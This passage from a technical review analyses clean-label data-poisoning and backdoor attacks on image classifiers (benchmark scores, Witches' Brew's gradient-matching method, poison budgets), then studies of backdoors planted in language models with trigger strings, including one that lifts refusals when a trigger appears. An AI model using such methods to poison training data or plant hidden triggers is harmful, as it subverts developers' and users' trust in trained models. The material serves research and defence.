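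The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 random combinations of target and base images. Xu and colleagues found that some targets are far easier to attack than others, so using the same combinations removes one source of luck from the comparison.

For the transfer test, the attacker receives the weights of one pretrained ResNet-18. The white-box score is the success rate against that network, and the black-box score is the average success rate against two other convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch test, the researcher trains one network of each architecture on each set of poisons, which takes 300 training runs per attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number of victims small so that labs with modest computing resources could run the benchmark.

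The benchmark also has a version on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Its transfer victims use networks pretrained on the first 100 classes, and its from-scratch victim is a VGG16. The from-scratch test has only 25 trials, so its standard errors reach 10 percentage points.

### The scores

Bullseye Polytope (BP) refines the convex polytope (CP) attack. The CP attacker can stop as soon as the target lies anywhere inside the figure that the poisons form, even at its edge, so a victim that computes slightly different features may place the target outside. The BP attacker aims to put the target near the centre by giving every poison the same weight $c_j$ in the CP formula, instead of searching for weights that work. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering poisoned images out of training data, reports that BP transfers more reliably between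 networks.

The table gives success rates in percent. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch, has no transfer scores.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch (average) | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
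| CP | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| BP | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| CLBD | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| HTBD | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

BP is the only attack that usually succeeds in the white-box transfer test on CIFAR-10. CP succeeds 33% of the time, down from 100% against CIFAR-100 features with a looser perturbation bound and a smaller training set.

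On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against a network the attacker has not seen, and some of those successes are luck. These networks have a clean accuracy of only 75% to 80%, so chance alone would produce a success rate of 2% to 3%.

On CIFAR-10, HTBD ranks fourth in the white-box column and first in the black-box column. The black-box order means little, though, because the scores are so close. HTBD leads CLBD, the lowest, by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 3 points.

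Other reversals are too large to be noise. On CIFAR-10 white-box transfer, CP beats FC by 11 points, while on TinyImageNet FC beats CP by 35. BP is the strongest attack in white-box transfer on CIFAR-10, but it succeeds only about 2% of the time when the victim trains from scratch, where Witches' Brew averages 26%. On TinyImageNet from scratch, BP succeeds in 11 of 25 trials and Witches' Brew in 8, too few trials to say which is better. But BP's rise from 2% to 44% between the two datasets is far beyond chance, and surprising for an attack built around a frozen feature extractor. Han and colleagues got a similar result in their own TinyImageNet test, where BP succeeded in 6 of 20 trials against a VGG16 trained from scratch.

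The first version of the paper included a gray-box test, one of two conditions missing from the later score tables. The victim in this test was a second ResNet-18 pretrained on the same CIFAR-100 data. CP scored 24% against the network the attacker knew and 7% against the second one, while FC scored 16% and 7%. Against different architectures, CP and FC scored 4.5% and 3.5%, respectively. For these attacks, most of the drop came from not knowing the exact weights, and knowing the architecture helped little.

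The published benchmark also has no score for end-to-end fine-tuning, a common way for a victim to adapt a public pretrained network by retraining every layer. In white-box tests of this condition, CP scored 17% and FC 4%.

### Errors and gaps in the benchmark

The published paper contains two sets of transfer scores for CIFAR-10. The main table has white-box scores of 22% for FC, 33% for CP, 5% for CLBD and 10% for HTBD. An appendix table of "complete" results has 16%, 24%, 3% and 2% for the same attacks. The black-box scores for these attacks are also lower in the appendix, at 3.5% to 4.5% instead of 6.5% to 9.5%.

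The appendix figures match the first version of the paper exactly, so they are probably left over from it. BP, which Schwarzschild and colleagues added later, has the same scores in both places, so the appendix table mixes old and new runs. All eight scores for the other attacks went up between versions. Repeating the same runs would be unlikely to produce that, so the experimenters probably also changed the setup.

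The main table's figures are better to cite because they match the project site and a separate appendix table on dataset size. The choice matters most for HTBD, where a rate of 2% is chance level and 10% means the attack has a weak effect.

The from-scratch average for HTBD, or one of the rates behind it, is also wrong. The paper gives an average success rate of 2.7%, but the rates for the three architectures are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.7%. The attack failed by either figure.

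Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues keep the scores, code and pretrained networks on a project site, where some details differ from the paper. The site lists FC's black-box score on TinyImageNet as 32%, while the paper gives 2%. The paper's figure is more likely to be right because it has a standard error of 5 points, which the researchers use only for rates near 0% or 100%. The site also lists the TinyImageNet victim trained from scratch as a VGG11, while the paper lists a VGG16.

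The leaderboard appears to have stopped growing. In June 2026, the site was still online but listed only the six attacks from the 2021 paper, without later ones such as Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. The entry rules may have discouraged submissions, because entrants must publicly host all 100 sets of poisoned images so that others can check the result without crafting new poisons.

The benchmark's design leaves out a good deal as well:

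- The images are tiny, at 32×32 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 64×64 for TinyImageNet, and the TinyImageNet victims trained from scratch are only about 59% accurate.
- All the victims are convolutional networks, so the scores carry no information about transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.
- No victim uses a defense beyond ordinary crops and flips.
- The white-box trials on CIFAR-10 all use the same pretrained ResNet-18. BP's standard error of 3.6 points covers the choice of targets but not the choice of network. The earlier experiments in the paper drew from ten trained copies for this reason.
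- The 100 targets are public. An attacker who tuned a method on them could raise its score without making it any better on new targets.

### Training setups in three papers from 2026

Three clean-label papers from 2026 show how far researchers have adopted a common setup. Two propose backdoor attacks, and the third, *SAGE*, proposes a defense and tests it against seven attacks.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that slightly brightens and darkens alternate pixels across the whole image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the pattern stands out statistically even when it is faint. The main victim model is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch using SGD, with batches of 256 images and a learning rate that falls smoothly from 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they altered the pixel values of 20 images by at most 10 out of 255, and the attack succeeded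 on 95.7% of triggered images, averaged over five runs.

Yang and colleagues could not enter their attack in the 2021 benchmark, which requires the trigger to be a 5×5 patch, so they ran nine other attacks in their own setup. Most of these, including Narcissus at 0.5%, succeeded less than 1% of the time on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues also tested Narcissus on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded 91% of the time. They followed the attack's default settings and altered 500 images, while Yang and colleagues altered 20 and capped pixel changes at 10 out of 255. The two results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge the attack. Yang and colleagues recognize this problem and include a separate comparison that uses each rival attack's published settings.

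They also tested more architectures than the 2021 benchmark does. With 20 poisons, their attack succeeded 98.8% of the time against DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.8% against ViT-Small, a transformer. The transformer also had lower clean accuracy (84% versus 96%), so it may have learned less of everything from a small dataset.

The second attack targets generative data augmentation, in which a developer enlarges a small dataset with images from a generative model. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that triggers added to the pixels, as in earlier attacks, work much less well on generated images than on photographs. They instead put the trigger into the internal representation that the model Stable Diffusion uses to produce an image. The 2021 benchmark has no generated images, so it cannot be used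 to measure that drop or evaluate the new attack.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to a clean model's confidence in the true class after the trigger is added to the image. The more confident the model, the less it needs the trigger. On ImageNet-10-S, average confidence was 0.33 for triggered photographs and 0.45 for triggered generated images, which fits this explanation. On a dataset of pets, the averages were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference too small to explain much.

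Their poisoning rate is hard to compare with the rates in other papers. They define it as a share of all images in the target class, including generated ones, so the same rate means more poisons when the developer generates more images. But their algorithm applies the rate only to the generated images. If a developer generates five images for each original, a nominal rate of 10% poisons about 8.3% of the class. They craft the trigger with a surrogate model that has the same architecture as the victim, and argue that this is reasonable because modern vision models often have similar backbones. Given the 2021 scores for FC, CP and BP, a test on a different architecture would also be useful.

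Only Han and colleagues use the 2021 benchmark. They write that they adopt its hyperparameters, optimizers and evaluation protocol for three targeted attacks, but several details differ:

| | 2021 benchmark, CIFAR-10 | Han and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per setting | 100 | 20 |
| Poisons in the transfer test | 25 | 500 |
| Starting learning rate for transfer | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Perturbation bound (out of 255) | 8 | 8, 16 and 22 |
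| Clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 transfer victim | 80% | about 95% |

The accuracy gap suggests a bigger difference than the other rows do. A victim with frozen CIFAR-100 features and 2,500 training images reaches about 80%, whereas a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reaches 95%. The victims in this study probably had many more images, or started from features already trained on CIFAR-10.

The success rates also differ. Without a defense and at a bound of 8, BP succeeds every time, compared with 85% in the benchmark. Gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, succeeds 75% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 45% in the benchmark. With 20 trials, the standard error on the 75% is about 10 points, so the 30-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Han and colleagues compare each defended victim with an undefended one from the same setup, so these differences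 do not undermine their defense results. However, their undefended rates are not comparable to the 2021 scores, even though they cite the same benchmark.

### Using a benchmark score

When attacks are tested in the same setup, a difference in their scores can be attributed to the attacks. In the benchmark, BP and CP had the same targets, number of poisons, pixel bound and victim network, so the 52-point gap between them on CIFAR-10 white-box transfer is good evidence that centring the target helps. Tuning may still explain part of the gap, because an attack adjusted to the benchmark has an advantage over one that uses its original settings.

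The same scores are poor predictions for any other setup. BP scores 85% when the attacker has the victim's exact pretrained weights and the victim trains only a new last layer. It scores 8.5% when the victim's architecture is unfamiliar to the attacker and about 2% when the victim trains from scratch. The 85% is a reasonable warning for a company that adapts a well-known public network without changing its layers, because that company resembles the white-box victim. None of the columns closely matches a company that trains a transformer on its own data.

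Low scores are no better as predictions, because they apply only to the attacks tested. In the first version of their paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four attacks, found that none worked against training from scratch, and concluded that many poisoning methods "do not pose a practical threat". When they added Witches' Brew, the highest average score on the same from-scratch test rose from under 3% to 26%.

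Model owners can get a more relevant estimate by running the attacks on their own training recipe. The code on the project site includes a script for testing a set of poisons outside the benchmark's conditions.

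## Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch

Witches' Brew was the only attack in the benchmark that succeeded more than a few percent of the time against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues designed it for an attacker who knows the victim model's architecture but not its random starting weights, the order of its training images or the random augmentations applied to them.

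### Why feature collision fails from scratch

Feature collision (FC), convex polytope and Bullseye Polytope (BP) all place poisons near or around the target in the feature space of an existing network. A victim that trains from scratch starts with random weights and learns its own features, so the poisons are aimed at a feature space the victim's network does not have. The poisons also help shape the new features, which is why the single-poison attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer.

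Geiping and colleagues compared several objectives in their own crafting procedure. Each objective used one crafting network, the same augmentation and a poison budget of 1% of CIFAR-10. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a pixel bound of 16 out of 255, the FC objective succeeded in 1.25% of trials (one victim in 80) and the BP objective in 3.75%. Gradient matching, the objective in Witches' Brew, succeeded in 90%.

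The older objectives did much better against a six-layer convolutional network. FC reached 52.5% and BP 78.75%, compared with 86.25% for gradient matching. The standard errors are 8 to 13 points, so the gap between BP and gradient matching may be noise. Geiping and colleagues attribute the older objectives' success to the shallower network. But they also doubled the pixel bound to 32 for that network, so the looser bound may explain some of the improvement.

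### Matching gradients instead of features

When a victim trains on an image, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change every weight. An attacker who could add the target photograph to the training set under the wrong label would produce a gradient that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but can alter correctly labelled ones so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.

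Write $\ell_t(\theta)$ for the loss on the target under the attacker's label, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on the $i$-th of $P$ poisons under its correct label. The two gradients to align are $g_t=\nabla\ell_t(\theta)$ and $g_p=\nabla\ell_1(\theta)+\dots+\nabla\ell_P(\theta)$. The attacker takes a clean trained network, holds its weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the perturbations $\Delta$ to minimize

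$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients are taken with respect to the weights of every layer, whereas FC compares only the output of the last feature layer.

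Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, which varies greatly over a training run. When Geiping and colleagues replaced it with the Euclidean distance between the gradients, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 61%. Euclidean distance worked better only on very thin versions of ResNet-18.

They also give a condition under which the attack makes progress. Suppose the victim takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on its training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and let $\gamma$ be the angle between that gradient and the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, the loss on the target under the attacker's label. The step lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ if

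$$\alpha\lambda<\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ can change. In words, the angle has to be less than 90 degrees and the step small enough. (The formal statement in the paper has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof has it this way round.)

Aligning the gradients does not guarantee success, because the attacker aligns them at one set of weights and the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues call alignment throughout training their strongest assumption, and they checked it by comparing a poisoned ResNet-18 with a clean one. Both networks showed positive alignment early in training, but only the poisoned one kept it to the end. In the clean network, ordinary training later pushed against the attacker's label.

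### Augmentation, restarts and ensembles

Three additions to the basic method deal with different kinds of uncertainty. The first is augmenting the poisons during crafting. The victim randomly shifts, crops and flips its images, so the attacker does the same to the poisons at every crafting step and optimizes them to work after such changes.

The second is restarts. The attacker crafts the poisons several times from different random starting perturbations and keeps the set with the best alignment, because some starting points lead to weak poisons. The third is an ensemble, in which the attacker crafts the poisons on several networks at once. This prepares for the victim's unknown starting weights and, if the networks differ in design, for its unknown architecture.

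Geiping and colleagues measured how augmentation and ensembles affect the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a 1% budget and a bound of 16. The table gives success rates in percent with standard errors.

| Crafting networks | Augmentation while crafting | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100 ± 0 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5 ± 12.3 |
| 8 | No | No (as printed) | 78.75 ± 11.8 |
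| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25 ± 6.1 |

Ordinary augmentation by the victim cuts the basic attack's success from 100% to about a third, and augmentation during crafting restores most of it.

The row for eight networks is probably a misprint. As printed, it shows that using eight networks instead of one lowered success from 100% to 78.75% against a victim trained without augmentation. But Geiping and colleagues write that augmentation during crafting can replace a large ensemble, which makes sense only if the victim in that row was trained with augmentation. In that case, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%.

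Geiping and colleagues report that extra restarts improve success even with a single crafting network, but they show this only in a plot of success against crafting time, not in the table. Their standard setting is eight restarts of 250 steps each. With 50 steps instead of 250, success fell to 40%, so a re-run that cuts steps to save computing time could make the attack look much weaker than it is.

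These rates come from the ten attack cases, with eight victims each, that Geiping and colleagues used throughout their CIFAR-10 tests. They tuned the attack on a separate set of random cases, which guards against overfitting to the cases they reported. The ten cases still cover the dataset unevenly, since automobiles are the target in three of them and birds, deer, horses and ships are never targets.

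The attack gets weaker when the attacker wants several images misclassified at once. With the budget fixed at 1%, average success per target was 90% with one target, 65% with two and 36% with four. Raising the budget to 4% for four targets gave each one as many poisons as a single target had at 1%, but success only reached 65%. Clean accuracy barely changed in the single-target tests, falling from 92.25% to 92.12% in one comparison.

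### One average over three architectures

The benchmark holds the attacker to a tighter pixel bound of 8. Schwarzschild et al. and Geiping et al. both report the attack's scores on models trained from scratch. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials per architecture.

| Source and crafting networks | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, one network | 45 | 25 | 8 | 26.0 |
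| Geiping and colleagues, one ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 | 29.7 |
| Geiping and colleagues, four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 | 33.0 |
| Geiping and colleagues, two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 | 40.7 |

The first two rows differ only for MobileNetV2. Each row's average is correct, so this is not an arithmetic error. The 11-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance may explain it. Because Tom Goldstein worked on both papers, the benchmark is not a fully independent check of the attack.

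The benchmark's 26% average combines a gray-box test on ResNet-18 with two black-box tests on other architectures. The attack's success rate on ResNet-18 is more than five times its rate on VGG11, and the average for the two black-box tests alone is 16.5%. A company that trains a ResNet-18 and relies on the 26% figure would underestimate its risk by almost half, while one that trains a VGG11 would overestimate it about threefold.

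Adding more networks of the same architecture does not solve the problem of transfer to other architectures. Four ResNet-18s raised the success rate against ResNet-18 victims by 10 points, which could be due to chance, and had no clear effect on the other two architectures. Two networks of each of the three architectures raised the rate against VGG11 from 8% to 35%. Geiping and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily get around the transfer problem by mixing architectures. The test supports this only for victims whose architecture is in the mix, because it included no others.

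He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, also write that gradient matching suffers an "obvious degradation" when the victim's architecture changes. They consider ensembles too slow and too memory-hungry, and doubt that any ensemble can cover all the ways a victim might train. Their alternative uses one crafting network and looks for the nearby weights at which the poisons work worst:

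$$\min_{D_p}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;Q(\theta^*+v;\,D_T).$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of poisons, $\theta^*$ the weights of a network trained on the poisoned data, $v$ a small change to those weights of size at most $\rho$, and $Q$ the attacker's loss on the target set $D_T$. Poisons that still work at the nearby weights that are worst for the attacker are more likely to work in a different training run. The search uses only one architecture, but He and colleagues report that it also helps against other architectures.

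The attack's success rate against ResNet-18 is 45% in the benchmark and about 90% in the ablation tests, although both use a 1% budget. The benchmark's smaller pixel bound, 8 instead of 16, is one likely reason. The benchmark also uses 100 cases instead of ten and trains its victim models for 200 epochs, compared with 40 in the CIFAR-10 training recipe of Geiping and colleagues. No published comparison changes these one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

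### ImageNet with 0.1% of the images changed

Earlier from-scratch attacks required too much computation to run on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Geiping and colleagues crafted their poisons on publicly available pretrained networks, then trained new victims from random weights on the poisoned dataset. With 0.1% of the images altered by at most 8 out of 255, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-34. With 0.05% altered under the same bound, it succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. They trained only one victim per case on ImageNet, so the 80% is eight successes in ten cases, with a standard error of about 13 points.

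The attacker takes all the poisons from a single class, so the 0.1% budget on ImageNet covers a larger share of that class than the 1% budget does on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and 0.1% of the dataset is about as many images as an average class contains. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the dataset is a tenth of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would hold 0.01% of the dataset, far less than the shares that poisoning papers usually test.

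Geiping and colleagues also tested the attack when the victim collects only part of the data. They removed a random half of the training images, clean and poisoned alike, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five. The attack therefore does not need every poisoned image to be present, but because random removal leaves the proportion of poisons unchanged, these runs don't show whether it would work if poisons made up a smaller share of the class.

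The most realistic test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the architecture or training settings. Geiping and colleagues raised the pixel bound to 32, uploaded the poisoned data for one target and trained five models. The paper counts an attack as successful when the model ranks the attacker's label first, which happened in one of the five models, though the label was among the top five predictions in all of them.

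### Cost and success compared with MetaPoison

MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work against deep networks trained from scratch. It approximates the victim's training more directly than Witches' Brew does. The attacker simulates two training steps on data that includes the poisons, measures the loss on the target under the attacker's label, and changes the poisons to reduce that loss. So that the poisons work on more than one network, the attacker repeats this on 24 networks at different stages of training and replaces each with a new, randomly initialized one when it reaches the last stage.

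*MetaPoison* reports that altering 1% of CIFAR-10 images gave its attack success rates of 40% to 90% against victims trained from scratch, across the architectures and pairs of classes tested. Feature-collision (FC) poisons never succeeded in that setting at any budget. When the victim instead fine-tuned a pretrained network, about 25 MetaPoison images among 50,000 were enough for 100% success. These poisons were not near the target in feature space, so a defender who looks for collisions might miss them.

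MetaPoison's poisons also transferred between architectures. Those crafted on a ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures, including a VGG13, but those crafted on the VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet-20. On the benchmark, Witches' Brew succeeded only 8% of the time when transferred from a ResNet to a VGG network. The setups differ too much to rank the two attacks, because the MetaPoison attacker could also shift colours, used 24 crafting networks and faced victims that by default did not augment their images.

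Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison costs as much as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. Crafting takes three training steps per round, each costing about as much as two epochs, for 60 rounds on 24 networks, which makes 8,640 epochs. Preparing the 24 networks adds 253. (The sum they write out for the preparation comes to 276, but the difference is trivial.)

Counted the same way, Witches' Brew takes far less compute because it processes only the poisons. On CIFAR-10, 250 steps over 1% of the images with eight restarts process about 20 epochs' worth of images, though each step takes more compute than an ordinary training step. The attacker also has to train one clean network. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimate that the attack takes under four GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 GPU-days for MetaPoison.

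The MetaPoison paper describes a much lighter computational load of 5,760 passes through a network per poison, about half as many as FC needs. The two accounts are compatible because an FC pass involves only the poison, whereas a MetaPoison pass also processes the clean images that surround the poison in training. Crafting 500 MetaPoison images took about six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, which is manageable, but the computation becomes prohibitive on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

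Witches' Brew also succeeded more often than MetaPoison when Geiping and colleagues ran both attacks against the same kinds of victim. Against ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, Witches' Brew had a success rate of 90%, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Against the six-layer network, the rates were 86.25% and 35%.

These gaps probably overstate the difference between the two attacks. The MetaPoison team had tuned its attack for a bound of 8 combined with colour shifts, and Geiping and colleagues say its weaker results may be due to its settings. In the six-layer test they ran MetaPoison with a bound of 16 and Witches' Brew with 32, because MetaPoison seemed to overfit at the looser bound. All five MetaPoison researchers also worked on Witches' Brew, so they knew the older attack well, but they tuned only the newer one for this comparison.

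### Re-runs by other groups

Two independent groups have run the attack against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 79%, and Han and colleagues report 75%. Both results support the central claim that gradient matching still works when the victim model is trained in a new random run. But the benchmark's success rate is 45%, so the attack's strength on an ordinary ResNet-18 remains uncertain by about 30 percentage points.

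In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon, Peery (2023) ran the attack on DeiT-Ti/16, a small vision transformer. In all three tests, Peery fine-tuned the model from public pretrained weights instead of training it from scratch. The pixel bound was 32, four times the benchmark's.

| | Poisons added partway through training | Heavy augmentation | Light augmentation |
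|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Images altered | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Restarts | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Victims trained | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 0 | 8 |

In the first test, Peery trained a network for five epochs on clean data, crafted the poisons on it and then continued training the same network on the poisoned data. The victim therefore started from the weights at which the attacker had aligned the gradients, and the attack worked. In the second test, a new victim started again from the public weights, and the attack failed. This fits the theory if alignment weakens as the victim's weights move away from the crafting network's, but one target and one victim per test is very weak evidence.

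Peery interprets the failure as a sign that vision transformers are naturally more robust to poisoning than convolutional networks. The third test is evidence against this, because the same architecture, trained with only random crops and flips, misclassified its target in all eight runs. The heavy augmentation in the second test, which blends pairs of training images, is a more likely cause of the failure, but this is not certain because the dataset, image size, number of poisons and number of restarts also changed between the two tests. The eight victim models in the third test also shared a single target, a dog that the attacker wanted labelled as a frog, and reached only 71% to 74% clean accuracy, compared with about 92% for the ResNet-18 in the original experiments.

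## Poison count, dataset size, batch size and learning rate

Papers on image poisoning usually give the attacker's budget as a share of the training set, most often 1%. This allows fair comparison only if the same share has the same effect on small and large datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with the four attacks they had re-run, altering 1% of the images each time as they enlarged the training set from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

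### One percent of a small dataset and of a large one

The table gives success rates in percent, with each attack in its own baseline setup. Standard errors are about 4 to 7 points.

| Training images (poisons) | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5) | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 2,500 (25) | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 10,000 (100) | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 20,000 (200) | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 30,000 (300) | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
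| 40,000 (400) | 80 | 43 | 68 | 62 |
| 50,000 (500) | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

With a 1% budget, CP always succeeds on a dataset of 500 images and CLBD almost never does. On a dataset of 50,000 images, CLBD succeeds 92% of the time and CP 26%. A researcher could make either attack look stronger by choosing the dataset size.

CP probably weakens when the training set grows because the victim model can no longer fit every poison, which the attack's geometric guarantee requires it to do. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer, which is enough to fit almost any labelling of 500 images but not of 50,000. The larger set also contains many more correctly labelled images that resemble the target.

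The success rate of CLBD, whose victim trains from scratch, stays near zero up to 200 poisons and then climbs steeply. The clean images increased along with the poisons, so the experiment cannot show whether the network needs a minimum number of patched images or learns little when trained on only a few thousand images.

Two of the figures do not fit the baselines. The CP baseline also had 5 poisons among 500 images, and it succeeded in 88% of trials. At that rate, about 50 successes in a row would happen less than once in 500 attempts. FC succeeded in 92% of its baseline trials with only 50 poisons among 50,000 images, but in 78% of trials here with 500 poisons. Some settings probably differed from the baselines in undocumented ways. The trends for CP and CLBD are far too large for such differences to explain, but FC's rise from 46% to 78% is less certain.

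Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment in their benchmark's transfer setup. CP rose from 19% at 500 images to 33% at 2,500, then fell to 4% at 50,000. FC varied between 2% and 23% without a steady trend, and neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%.

CP, CLBD and HTBD all did best at 2,500 images, the size the benchmark uses. This peak may be an artefact, because the scores at that size match the revised benchmark, where all four attacks did better than in the paper's first version. If the experimenters did not re-run the other sizes, the table mixes results from two setups.

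### More poisons in a dataset of fixed size

They also kept the transfer dataset at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons. The table gives success rates in percent. "Several networks" means the attacker crafted the poisons on several architectures at once.

| Attack | White-box: 50 poisons | 100 | 250 | Black-box: 50 poisons | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 23 | 59 | 93 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
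| FC, several networks | 17 | 40 | 79 | 19.5 | 33 | 69 |
| CP | 24 | 38 | 49 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| CP, several networks | 22 | 33 | 47 | 22 | 28 | 37 |
| CLBD | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| HTBD | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

Six of the twelve series rose by 15 points or more with a larger budget, although Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the increases as "almost always small". FC gained 70 points in the white-box test, and FC crafted on several networks gained about 50 points in the black-box test. The description fits only the two backdoor attacks, which did not improve at all, and CP against unfamiliar networks.

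The number of poisons also affects which attack does better. CP beat FC at the benchmark's 25 poisons, but FC led by 21 points at 100 poisons and by 44 at 250.

However, the large gains require an unrealistic number of poisons. All the poisons come from one class of 250 images, so 250 poisons means altering every image in that class and 100 means altering 40% of them. The Google Images searches described earlier suggest that even an attacker who controlled the five largest sources would fall short of 40% for every class, since those sources together provided between 20 (for "frog") and 36 (for "dog") of the first 100 results. At 50 poisons, a fifth of the class, FC and CP both succeed about a quarter of the time at best.

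### Language models and a near-constant number of documents

The choice between share and count matters more for language models because their training sets are so big. Developers first train a model on text mostly from the public web (pretraining), then fine-tune it to follow instructions. Earlier pretraining attacks assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the text, which is 260 million tokens (word fragments) in a training set of 260 billion.

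Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ideal amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained three models for each combination of model size and poison count.

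Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wants a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) rose after the trigger, rather than calculating an attack success rate. They counted a rise of 50 as a success.

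The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents' share of the tokens was about twenty times larger for the smallest model (0.0035%) than for the largest (0.00016%), but the results did not clearly differ.

Larger models in this experiment also trained on more data. The extra clean text might weaken the backdoor while a larger model learns it from fewer examples, and these effects could cancel out. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well over this fourfold range. They did not repeat the check with the two larger models.

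Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many points in pretraining. They resumed training from the halfway point and included poisoned text that switched from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

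Souly and colleagues needed more poisons in total when they packed more into each batch, the group of examples that produces one weight update. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 poisons last about ten updates if they fill a tenth of each batch, but only two if they fill half. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test this separately.

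250 poisons is therefore not a general threshold. When Pythia was trained on batches made up entirely of poisons, the German backdoor needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to work well. This held whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisons the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor. The attack's success rate passed 80% at 50 to 90 poisons, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

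To describe the trend, they fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, with $n$ the dataset size and $\beta$ the number of poisons:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

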